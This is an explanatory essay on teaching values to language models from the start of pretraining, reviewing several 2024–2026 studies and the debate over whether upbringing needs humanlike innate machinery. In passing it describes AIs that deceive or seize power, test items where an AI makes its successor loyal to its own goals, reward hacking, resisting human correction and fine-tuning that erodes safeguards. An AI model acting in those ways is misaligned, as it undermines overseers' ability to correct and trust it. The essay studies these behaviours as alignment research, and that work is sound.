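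The engineers' choice of hypotheses also limits what a machine can learn. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues warn that a machine with too little built in will learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much may be unable to represent the morality people actually have. Their own model adds all kinds of welfare into a single number, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that this discards the hierarchical structure of human values. The model also has no principle of desert and no rules that hold whatever the consequences, such as a rule against lying. A hypothesis that the designers left out has in effect a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by how well it predicts the evidence, no evidence can raise it. Such a machine could never conclude that lying is wrong in itself, however many honest people it watched.

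## Values from the start of training: the proposal to raise language models

A language model gets most of its starting point from pretraining, and developers usually begin teaching it values only afterwards. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose teaching values from the first word of training, which they compare to raising a child. The essay appeared in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in February 2026. Several teams have pretrained language models to test whether teaching values this early helps, and their results differ on how early it must start.

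### A coating of values

Aydin and colleagues compare current practice to putting lipstick on a pig. During pretraining, a model picks up most of its ways of reasoning, along with whatever values its training text contains. Post-training then adds good behaviour on top. They think this good behaviour is superficial because people can often get round a model's safeguards, and because developers sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose. They also think developers arrived at this order without choosing it on its merits. Early models were so limited that developers mainly wanted to make them more capable, and they added a step for values only when values became a pressing problem.

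In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how easily further training undoes safety training. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were already close to their behaviour after pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

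Ji and colleagues call this tendency *elasticity* and derive a rule for it. When a little further training disturbs a model, the model loses most of what it learned from its smaller sets of text:

(size of the set) × (change in how well the model fits it) = about the same for every set

Suppose a model's pretraining text is 1,000 times as long as the text used to teach it values. If further training worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 1 unit, it will worsen the fit to the values text by about 1,000 units. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring does nearly all the stretching.

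The derivation makes simplifying assumptions about the texts, and Ji and colleagues did not follow any model through all of its training. Still, the derivation suggests a reason, unrelated to childhood, for putting values into pretraining. The rule depends on how much text is used to teach the values, not on when the model is trained on it. If the amount is all that matters, starting early helps only because it leaves room for more text.

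### Five ingredients

Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the pretraining text in five ways:

- *First-person perspective*: Ordinary pretraining text has countless authors, so a model learns to imitate any of them. Aydin and colleagues would present all of it as the experience of one continuing "I". Instead of just the opening of *Moby Dick*, the model would get a sentence in which "I" sits down to read *Moby Dick* today, followed by the opening.
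- *Lived experience*: Facts would come with a setting and a response to them. "I" reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data and notices how one lie required more lies. Or a kind grandfather explains forestry, and talks about stewardship as he does so.
- *Social interaction*: The text would include scripted conversations in which "I" is a student, friend or relative. In one, the grandfather says that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and "I" agrees.
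- *Ordered data*: Developers usually shuffle pretraining text. Aydin and colleagues would start with simple definitions of honesty, go on to historical cases of corruption, and leave hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law until later.
- *Early commitment to values*: The text would reflect the chosen values from the very beginning.

They expect that if a model learns skills, knowledge and values all through the same "I", it will be hard to use the skills without the values. This is a conjecture, and they describe their essay as food for thought. They also draw the comparison with children, pointing out that people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has ever brought up to have good values, but they warn against relying too heavily on such intuitions.

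Learning from scripted conversations is far from an actual upbringing. A toddler who grabs a toy finds out how the other child reacts. The model would only learn to predict a conversation that someone else had already written, and nothing it did would change the grandfather's reply.

Nobody could rewrite that much text by hand, so Aydin and colleagues suggest using existing language models to do it. These "teachers" have only superficial values, but they should behave well in a closed setting where nobody tries to manipulate them. The student model would learn the same values more deeply. It would presumably learn the teacher's mistakes more deeply too, which would make them harder to correct. Aydin and colleagues accept that a model raised this way might be less adaptable, which could put off companies that want to build very different products on one model.

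### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a simple way of putting values into pretraining. They suspected that a model acting as an AI assistant behaves as AIs do in its pretraining text, and a good deal of that text is about AIs that deceive people or seize power. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models got extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions and chose well or badly.

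The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. They had written documents to match some of the questions but not others. This is how often the models chose the misaligned answer before any post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
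|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents about good behaviour for each of those questions. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence, although those questions concerned similar risks. Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about an AI facing such a decision has not learned what is wrong with the bad option.

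The benefit lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the post-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The model trained with the good examples did slightly worse on general tests of ability. The good examples also didn't prevent models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour from behaving badly in other ways, as models that learned reward hacking did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

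The timing result fits poorly with the view that values must come first. Adding the good examples only in roughly the last tenth of base training (everything before post-training) gave most of the benefit, with about a tenth as many added tokens. If base training is comparable to childhood, then good examples during most of that childhood made little difference. Before post-training, late examples had a larger effect than examples spread throughout. After post-training, the model with examples throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that got them in a short extra stage at the very end.

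### Reflections from the first document

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested a method much closer to the original proposal, and three of the people who made that proposal (Aydin, Anderson and West) worked on the study. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and people's rights. Another language model used it to write short first-person reflections, which the researchers inserted into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each reflection was about 50 tokens long and responded to the preceding text in the document. Together, the reflections made up only about half a percent of the training text.

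The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same reflections the same number of times, but only in a final stage. Others trained on them both ways or not at all. All the models then had the same post-training, on conversations written to match the character in the reflections.

Minder and colleagues tested the models on the constitution and on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. This table gives the lead of the model with reflections throughout over the one that got them late, in percentage points:

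| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hardest questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The larger model with late reflections did no better on the dilemmas than one with no reflections. The model with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest priorities, while the models with late reflections or none ranked learning and creativity highest.

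The growth from 4 points to 19 is the most encouraging result so far for Aydin and colleagues' proposal, because it suggests that small experiments underestimate the benefit. But two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The number of parameters and the amount of text both increased, so nobody can tell which one mattered, and the researchers reported only one run of each kind. The result also reversed in one category, where the model without any reflections was the least likely to choose an action that resisted human correction. That may be chance, because there were few such dilemmas, but anyone who wants a model's values to be hard to change should check whether the model also becomes harder to correct.

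Early reflections had little effect on their own. Before post-training, the larger model trained with them made misaligned choices 2.8 points less often than the one trained without them. After post-training, the gap was 18.2 points, and it depended on using post-training conversations that matched the character in the reflections. A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training has to attach the role of assistant to the right one. Minder and colleagues call this *persona binding*.

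To test whether anything from pretraining carried over, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it normally would, and it can only have learned them in pretraining.

### How well the lessons last

If a coating is the problem, further training is the real test of an early start. Minder and colleagues further trained their models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models got worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. Refusals of harmful requests declined much more. In one test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely repaired the damage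 in every model.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a clearer advantage. The researchers taught some models in both pretraining and post-training to reflect on whether their answers were safe, and taught others only in post-training. After further training on harmful examples, the models taught only in post-training soon lost the habit, while the others retained it better. The models taught in both stages had also had more practice, so the result doesn't show that the timing itself mattered.

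In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, compassion for animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents written like reports, which linked concern for animals to the character of AI assistants, and another copy on a similar number of compassionate answers to questions. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the copy trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. In a separate comparison, training on documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.

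The advantage didn't last through ordinary assistant training. After 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%. The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded, while Tice and colleagues' did not, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh started with a model that had already been through assistant training. But in another of their experiments they started with a model that had not, and ordinary assistant training greatly reduced its compassion too. The amount of text is a more likely explanation. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents came to about 5 million tokens, while even Tice and colleagues' late additions came to about 500 million. On Ji and colleagues' rule, the effect of the smaller set should fade first.

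### Why the studies disagree about timing

Tice and colleagues found that late teaching worked nearly as well as teaching throughout training, while Minder and colleagues found that it didn't work at all on unseen dilemmas. Model size can't explain the different results. If larger models gained more from an early start, the gap between late teaching and teaching throughout should have been wider in Tice and colleagues' models, which were more than twice as large.

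One likely reason is that the two teams were teaching different things. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs in situations much like those in the test, so a model needed to learn little more than what AIs do in such cases. Minder and colleagues' reflections were about ordinary documents, so the model had to apply the values to something new when it faced the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Late reflections were enough to make models refuse harmful requests, which post-training also taught directly, but not enough to change which values the models put first.

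Post-training may also have mattered. Minder and colleagues found that early reflections improved choices in the dilemmas only if post-training matched the reflections. Tice and colleagues used standard post-training data, which mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AIs, so early teaching could have given their models an advantage that didn't show up.

Another problem with Minder and colleagues' comparison is that the two models differed in more than timing. The early model learned to predict each document and the reflection on it together. In the late stage, the other model reread the documents but trained only on the reflections. In one of their small-scale experiments, a model that had reflections from the start but did not train on the harmful documents themselves did about as well on the constitution as a model with no reflections. So learning the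 facts and the response to them at the same time may be important, as Aydin and colleagues proposed, and the late model's disadvantage may not be due entirely to lateness.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) got a third answer in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they added harmful material, rewritten to explain what was wrong with it, and examples of refusing harmful requests. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. In ordinary use, the safest models were those given the added material after 20% or 60% of pretraining. But when the researchers used warning labels from the training text to steer the models away from harmful answers, adding the material from the start worked best. Models that were never trained on it were the least safe before post-training, so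 shielding a model from everything bad seems to be a poor way to raise it.

No study has yet isolated the effect of early teaching. In all of these experiments, the "early" models kept getting the lessons until pretraining ended. To test whether the beginning is special, researchers would have to compare three models that get the same lessons, one only in the first tenth of the text, one only in the middle, and one only in the last tenth. If only the total amount matters, all three should end up much the same.

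### What nobody has tried

Of the five ingredients, these studies have tested only early commitment to values at any length. There is some evidence for the first-person perspective. When Minder and colleagues rewrote the reflections in the third person, the model did little better on the constitution than one with no reflections. But they tried this only at the smaller size, and they added reflections to only one document in ten, whereas the proposal was to present everything the model reads as the experience of a single "I".

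Sam and colleagues' delayed start is a crude test of ordered data. They note that people also usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. But nobody in these studies arranged moral lessons from simple to difficult. Lived experience and social interaction are also untested in anything like the proposed form, though all three are the parts of the proposal that most resemble a childhood. Sam and colleagues did include short exchanges in which an assistant refuses a request, but these are very different from conversations with a grandfather.

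Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, would add a sixth ingredient, rules that a computer can check throughout the upbringing. They propose this because it is hard to check which values a model has absorbed from stories. They present this as a development of Turing's idea of educating a child machine. Each rule has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, a program counts how many rules each one breaks at the highest priority, and moves down a level only if they are tied.

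If an attacker asks where somebody is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule about life and lying breaks the rule about truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody has to write an exception to the rule against lying, and the program still records the lie as a violation. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide. Drechsler and Plump suggest passing such cases to a human teacher and turning the answers into new lessons.

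Drechsler and Plump wrote a short program to demonstrate the comparison, but they have not raised a model with it. This version checks only whether an action breaks a rule, so endangering one person counts the same as endangering a hundred. Designers can make a rule absolute, and the program checks absolute rules first. Drechsler and Plump made the rule against discrimination absolute, so the program would let someone die rather than discriminate. Before the program can start, something else has to decide whether an action counts as a lie or as manipulation, and learning to make that judgment is much of what a child has to learn. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program can reason correctly from a wrong description and reach a bad decision.

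### Early care and sensitive periods

Aydin and colleagues write that a model needs early values "just as a child needs a stable environment to mature". They cite no research on children to support this, though some exists. A *sensitive period* is a time when an experience affects development more than it would later. People often call it a *critical period* if missing the experience does permanent damage. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) describes the brain as particularly plastic at such times. The clearest examples involve the senses. A baby born with dense cataracts may never see well if surgeons remove them too late.

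The best evidence about social conduct comes from Romanian orphanages, where children had very little individual care. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, to foster families. Almas and colleagues (2012) asked teachers to rate the children's social skills at age eight. Children who moved to a foster family before they were 20 months old did as well as children who had never been in an institution. Those who moved later did no better than those assigned to stay.

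Humphreys and colleagues (2015) found that at about age twelve, boys from the foster-care group also showed fewer callous traits, such as a lack of guilt, than boys from the other group. The difference seemed to depend on how well caregivers had responded when a child was upset. Girls showed no such difference.

The project assigned children at random, so it provides strong evidence that family care improves social conduct. Its evidence about timing is weaker because it did not randomize the age at which children moved, and those who moved later had also spent longer in an institution. Many studies of language models likewise confound the timing of training with its amount. Minder and colleagues could separate the two by giving two models the same reflections at different times. It would be unethical to run the equivalent experiment on children by varying when they were neglected.

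For ordinary families, the evidence is only correlational. Raby and colleagues (2015) followed 243 people in Minnesota from birth to age 32. Those whose mothers had responded sensitively to them in their first few years were more socially competent, and this did not fade as they grew up. Some of the association may be due to genes that mothers and children share.

These findings support the claim that early care matters, but Aydin and colleagues need evidence about when values are learned. None of these studies compared children who learned particular values early with children who learned them late. The children in orphanages had missed having someone who came when they cried, not lessons about honesty. Children's moral judgments also stay open to change for years, as they did in Bandura and McDonald's experiment, and adults change their minds too. Early care may make a child receptive to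 moral teaching that mostly comes later.

### "Early" in a brain and in a network

Artificial neural networks have something like critical periods too. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes image-recognition networks that were first trained on blurred pictures, similar to what a baby with cataracts sees. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully recovered after the pictures became sharp. Blur did the most damage early in training, when a normal network improves fastest. Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes in the brain, which can't explain the effect in artificial networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) traces a similar effect in very simple networks to the number of layers and the structure of the data, and suggests that critical periods in brains may have the same causes.

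That makes the comparison with children more plausible, but a network's critical period is much easier to reopen. The *learning rate* sets how far each example can change a network's internal numbers. According to *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), raising it again at intervals almost completely prevents the lasting damage. Developers usually lower the rate towards zero as pretraining ends, which is partly why a network becomes less plastic. Unlike foster parents, they can raise it again, or go back to a copy saved before the damage and train it differently.

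All these experiments concern perception or simple learning tasks, and an early window for learning to see doesn't imply one for acquiring values. Models and children also differ in what they can take in at the start. A model that has read only its first few thousand documents can't yet follow a sentence, so a reflection on honesty teaches it at most which words tend to occur together. Aydin and colleagues admit that basic language has to come before conversation. A newborn can't follow a lesson on honesty either, but being fed and comforted doesn't require language. Text therefore can't provide the early experience that seems to matter most for children's conduct.

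"Late" also means something different for a language model than for a child. By the age of eight, a child has spent years sharing, quarrelling and making up with people who remember what happened. A language model in the last tenth of its pretraining has processed an enormous amount of text but hasn't yet had a conversation with anyone. Tice and colleagues' late teaching came near the end of the model's development, measured by the amount of text processed, but before the model had ever acted as an assistant. The equivalent for a child would be moral lessons given before the child had met another person.

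## What is innate: the objection that upbringing needs a human brain

Bringing up a language model makes sense only if the model responds to its upbringing somewhat as a child would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI might destroy humanity, explained in 2008 why he did not expect an AI to respond that way. He had heard about an old television show in which the heroes board an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry loose the lever that controls this ability and install it on their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it was attached to. Yudkowsky called this mistake the detached lever fallacy and thought that anyone who planned to make an AI kind by giving it loving parents was committing it.

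### Fur that thickens in the cold

An animal that grows a thick coat in response to cold needs more inherited design than one that has a thick coat all year, even though the cold seems to matter more than the genes. Both animals need genes for growing the coat, but the first also needs genes for detecting cold and genes that connect the two.

Yudkowsky thought the same was true of a child who becomes kind when people treat her kindly. She has inherited a tendency to return kindness for kindness, and a lizard brought up in the same family would not become kind. People overlook the inherited part because nearly all children have it, whereas upbringing visibly differs from family to family.

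Children also don't always copy what they experience. If the adults around them speak a makeshift mixture of languages with little grammar, children turn it into a creole, with a full grammar they can't have got from the adults. An AI might likewise change what it is taught in systematic ways that nobody intended.

This argument doesn't require babies to know right from wrong, so evidence that children learn their values doesn't refute it. The children in Bandura and McDonald's experiment learned a way of judging from a woman they had just met. Yudkowsky could reply that they could do this because human children are disposed to treat adults as guides.

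However, the point about fur doesn't apply to every kind of learning. A program that can learn any language from examples may be much shorter than a complete grammar of French, because the examples supply the details. If children become kind mostly through a general ability to learn, they could inherit little that is specific to kindness. Yudkowsky also wrote that an AI that wants only to make paperclips would still want that after a loving upbringing. This is plausible for a machine whose goal is fixed beforehand, but a neural network has no such goal before training, and Aydin and colleagues propose to turn that training into an upbringing.

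Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since restated the objection for trained networks, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they guess at why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a template, since other people's brains worked in much the same way. This pretending was never fully separate from their own feelings, so imagining another person's pain hurt a little. A network that learns to predict people can't do this because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain as it would learn about anything else outside itself.

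They admit that their story about our ancestors is speculative. But the objection needs only the weaker claim that a mind can understand what others feel without feeling anything itself. Yudkowsky had already made this claim in *Sympathetic Minds*.

### A reward function that parents can't edit

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make AI safer, describes the inherited part in more detail in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He thinks children acquire their goals and preferences by a kind of reinforcement learning. The designer of the biscuit-sharing robot wrote its reward function, but parents can't change their child's, which is in her brain. They can only do things that her brain may or may not treat as rewarding.

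Suppose a girl enjoys thinking defiant thoughts. She gets that reward the moment she has such a thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Her parents may praise her a few times a day, and because they can't see what she is thinking, they sometimes praise her just after she has got away with something. She may not like the praise. She also goes on learning after she leaves home, so habits that suited life with her parents can give way to ones that better suit her own reward function.

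Byrnes concludes that ordinary differences in parenting have little effect on children's adult personalities. He excludes abuse and neglect, so the findings from Romanian orphanages don't contradict his conclusion. He could attribute the lasting benefits associated with sensitive mothering in the Minnesota study to genes that mothers and children share.

*Social drives 1* distinguishes inborn drives from learned desires and argues that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting some reward. If so, praise alone can't make a child permanently kind. Something inborn, such as pleasure at another person's relief, has to keep rewarding her for kindness after the praise stops.

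Developers have an advantage over parents because they write the reward function themselves. But they would have to know what to write, and like parents, they can't reliably see what the learner is thinking when they reward it. They can also turn learning off, so that desires last without further reward. That would preserve whatever the model had learned, including anything its developers hadn't noticed.

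### Shard theory's reply

In *Shard Theory*, a series of posts, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. They think evolution gave us fairly simple rewards, and that we learn our values within our lifetimes from those rewards and our experience. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises one of their examples. You tell a joke, your friend smiles, and your brain's reward system responds. Your brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit your friend or tell the joke. After many such occasions you have a "shard" of value that influences your decisions when friends are involved. You might then help a friend who will never find out, although no gene codes for valuing friendship.

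Pope and Turner's main argument for simple inborn rewards is that genes can't refer directly to ideas the brain has yet to learn. For example, each person learns the concept of death from experience, and the nerve cells that come to represent it differ from one person to another, so genes can't connect a fear to those cells in advance.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this would prove too much. Genes build spines and retinas without access to a finished one, and he saw no reason they couldn't build a fear of death the same way. In the discussion that followed, *The heritability of human values*, Pope and Turner answered that they were describing a constraint on how genes can influence values, not denying that they do. I think this answer works, because a learned concept, unlike a spine, doesn't form in a predictable place. But it doesn't show that the inborn rewards are simple.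 Byrnes, who accepts the point about concepts, estimated in the same discussion that describing our inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. A program of that length is short enough to write, but nobody knows what it should contain.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope explained why he would still take people as a model. He compared the problem to reproducing a painting without knowing which of its features matter. A photograph copies the colours more exactly than a human painter could, but it misses the texture and smell of the paint, which the painter would get roughly right without trying. We don't fully know what our values are, so Pope thinks we should copy the process that produces them instead of training a machine on a list of them.

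The interviewer asked Pope why he didn't recommend giving machines a childhood. Pope answered that standard training is already much like human learning, since both consist mostly of prediction with some reward on top. He said that further similarities probably wouldn't matter much and that some would be harmful. For example, a person can adopt a new moral philosophy just by thinking about it, without any outward sign, and Pope would rather not build a machine that could do that. ErisApprentice (2024) writes in *Shard Theory* that shard theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning but neglects top-down influences on learning in the brain. If a person's general beliefs affect which lessons she takes from an experience, then rewards and situations alone won't explain her values.

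### What the two sides would predict

Both sides think that people inherit something that matters and also learn a great deal, and that a child's upbringing would not turn a lizard into a decent person. They disagree about how much of the human inheritance a machine would need. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human kindness to the blood in an arm. A robot arm works without blood, and they argue that nobody should expect kindness to appear in a machine that had no need of it. Shard theorists prefer a comparison with flight. Engineers could build an aeroplane without repeating the evolution of birds because the aerodynamic principles that hold up a bird also hold up a much larger machine.

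If Yudkowsky is right, a network with good training but no human reward system should behave well in familiar situations and show quite different values in new ones. Small inborn differences between people should also lead to large differences in how they respond to the same upbringing. If shard theory is right, a machine's values should depend mainly on what it is rewarded for and in what circumstances, so even crude rewards can produce fairly humane values if the experience is suitable. Children's moral preferences should develop from simpler ones, such as a liking for smiles, so a specifically moral preference in very young babies would be some evidence against the theory.

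### Helpers and hinderers

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom seemed to have found such a preference in 2007. They showed 6- and 10-month-old babies a wooden shape with large eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed it up from below, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. The experimenters then offered the babies a choice between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 older babies and all 12 younger ones chose the helper. If the younger babies had chosen at random, the chance of all 12 picking the helper would have been 1 in 4,096.

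Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in 2012. The climber bounced up and down after it reached the top, so babies might have liked the helper because it appeared just before the bouncing. When Scarf and colleagues made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that Scarf's climber did not clearly look towards the top, so the babies may not have understood that it was trying to get there.

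Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used animated films and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper. Hamlin and Wynn had also reported that 75% of nine-month-olds preferred a puppet that helped another open a box. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) failed in two attempts to repeat that finding.

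The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that repeat well-known infant experiments together. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old on a version of the hill task, 567 of whom provided usable data. About 49% of those who saw a climber helped and hindered chose the helper. Other babies saw the same pushing done to an object with no apparent goal, and about 56% of them chose the shape that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker or develops later than earlier studies suggested, or doesn't exist.

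That is strong evidence about reaching in the hill task, but babies may still prefer helpers and show it in other ways. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a scene about a ball instead of a hill, measured where babies looked, and found a preference for the helper. The researchers suggest that looking may be a more sensitive measure because a baby reaches only once. Looking is also harder to interpret, since people look longer at many things they don't like. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of ManyBabies projects, warns that current methods have limitations that larger samples can't fix.

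These results fit shard theory better than a theory that babies judge conduct in their first months. But they do little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because an inborn disposition can appear later, as sexual desire does. The toddlers who gave fruit to a stranger at 19 months could have had an inborn tendency to help that most babies don't show at six months, or they could have learned to help, since they had had more than a year to do so.

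### What twins can show

Twin studies look for inborn influences in a different way. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. The simplest formula is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

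If the correlation is 0.7 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, so genes account for 40% of the variation. Subtracting 0.4 from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.3, so another 30% comes from whatever else makes children in the same family alike. The remaining 30% comes from things that make even identical twins differ, including measurement error.

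Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) applied this kind of analysis to parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour, such as sharing and comforting, in more than 9,000 pairs of British twins:

| Age | Genes | Environment that twins share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 47% |
| 7 | 61% | 3% |

Researchers in the United States pretended to hurt themselves in front of about 400 pairs of toddler twins and scored the children's concern. Here too, the influence of genes grew with age and the influence of the shared environment shrank. These scores didn't rely on parents, who might exaggerate how alike identical twins are.

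Heritability measures how much of the variation among people in a particular population comes from genetic differences, so the estimates for seven-year-olds don't show that a child's kindness is mostly genetic or that parents hardly matter. Nearly everyone is born with two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, since most people with fewer have lost them to accidents or disease. If every healthy child inherits the same basic capacity for sympathy, twin studies can't detect it, and that shared capacity is what Yudkowsky's argument is about. Twin studies would also miss the effect of teaching children to share if every family in the study did so.

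Heritability also doesn't measure how genes have their effect. A boy whose genes make him small may learn to be timid because bigger children push him around, and his timidity would count as heritable even though he learned it. In *Is This the "Golden Age" of Behavioral Genetics?*, Charney (2021) criticises the conviction, encouraged by decades of twin studies, that nearly all human behaviour is heritable, however much it depends on culture.

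Miller thought the twin evidence counted against shard theory, because the influence of genes grows with age, and it should shrink if people learn their values. Byrnes answered that people who inherit different reward functions will enjoy different things, and that they get more chances to find out what suits them as they grow up. A child who likes looking after others may have few opportunities to do so at two and many at seven. Pope and Turner said that their theory doesn't predict any particular heritability and that they would have guessed about 50% for most traits, so the figures are compatible with both views.

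The same point applies to machines. Suppose a developer trains a hundred copies of one network on a hundred different sets of text. The copies started out the same, so the "heritability" of any difference between them is zero. The network's design still matters, because a different design might have learned nothing from any of the texts.

### Children who don't mind

Better evidence would come from children who lack part of the usual inheritance but get an ordinary upbringing. Children with *callous-unemotional traits* come closest. They show little guilt or concern for other people's feelings, and their emotions tend to be shallow.

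Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) asked teachers to rate about 3,700 pairs of British seven-year-old twins. Genes accounted for roughly two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, and the environment that twins share accounted for none of it. Among children with serious behaviour problems who were also callous, genes explained 81% of the difference between them and other children. Among those with behaviour problems who were not callous, genes explained 30%, and the shared environment explained about as much.

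Upbringing seems to affect children with callous traits differently from other children. Jane Wootton and colleagues (1997) studied 166 children aged 6 to 13, most of whom had been referred to clinics. Ineffective parenting, such as inconsistent discipline, was associated with bad behaviour in children without callous traits. Callous children behaved badly whether or not their parents were effective. In a study by David Hawes and Mark Dadds (2005), parents of 56 boys with behaviour problems learned to reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour with time-outs. Boys with callous traits responded less well than the others to time-outs, but about as well to rewards.

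Alice Jones and colleagues (2010) tested what such children understand. They compared 96 boys, including some with psychopathic tendencies, which include callousness, and some who were autistic. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking, but they said they would care less about hurting someone. The autistic boys had trouble working out what people were thinking but cared as much as the others did. This is good evidence from human beings for the claim in *Sympathetic Minds* that understanding and sympathy can exist without each other.

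Of the evidence on children, these studies best support Yudkowsky's side, because the same upbringing has different effects on children whose brains differ. But they don't show that upbringing is powerless. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children, who had not inherited their genes from the parents raising them. Children whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, despite having had little or no contact with those mothers. The inherited risk had much less effect, however, if their adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them. Foster care also seemed to make the orphanage boys less callous. A child may need both the right kind of upbringing and the right inheritance, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

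Shard theorists can accept all of this, since callous children may not find some things rewarding that other children do, such as a friend's smile. The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks a good upbringing would work on any learner clever enough to understand it. Callous children are still much more like other children than any machine is, because they have human bodies, get hungry and bored, and like being praised.

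### Attempts to build the missing part

If sympathy needs inborn machinery, engineers could try to build it. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that sees one person hit another and hears the victim cry out. The robot is meant to feel something like anger or compassion, work out who was responsible, and step in. It would need seven abilities, ranging from having values based on its own body to understanding other people's goals.

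Their robot would have a simulated physiology, with variables that it must keep within limits and simulated hormones that affect how it perceives and learns. Its emotions would be combinations of four basic states. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad. Frustration follows when the good thing fails to happen, and relief when the bad thing does. How pleasant the robot's overall state is would then be:

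pleasantness = hope − fear + relief − frustration

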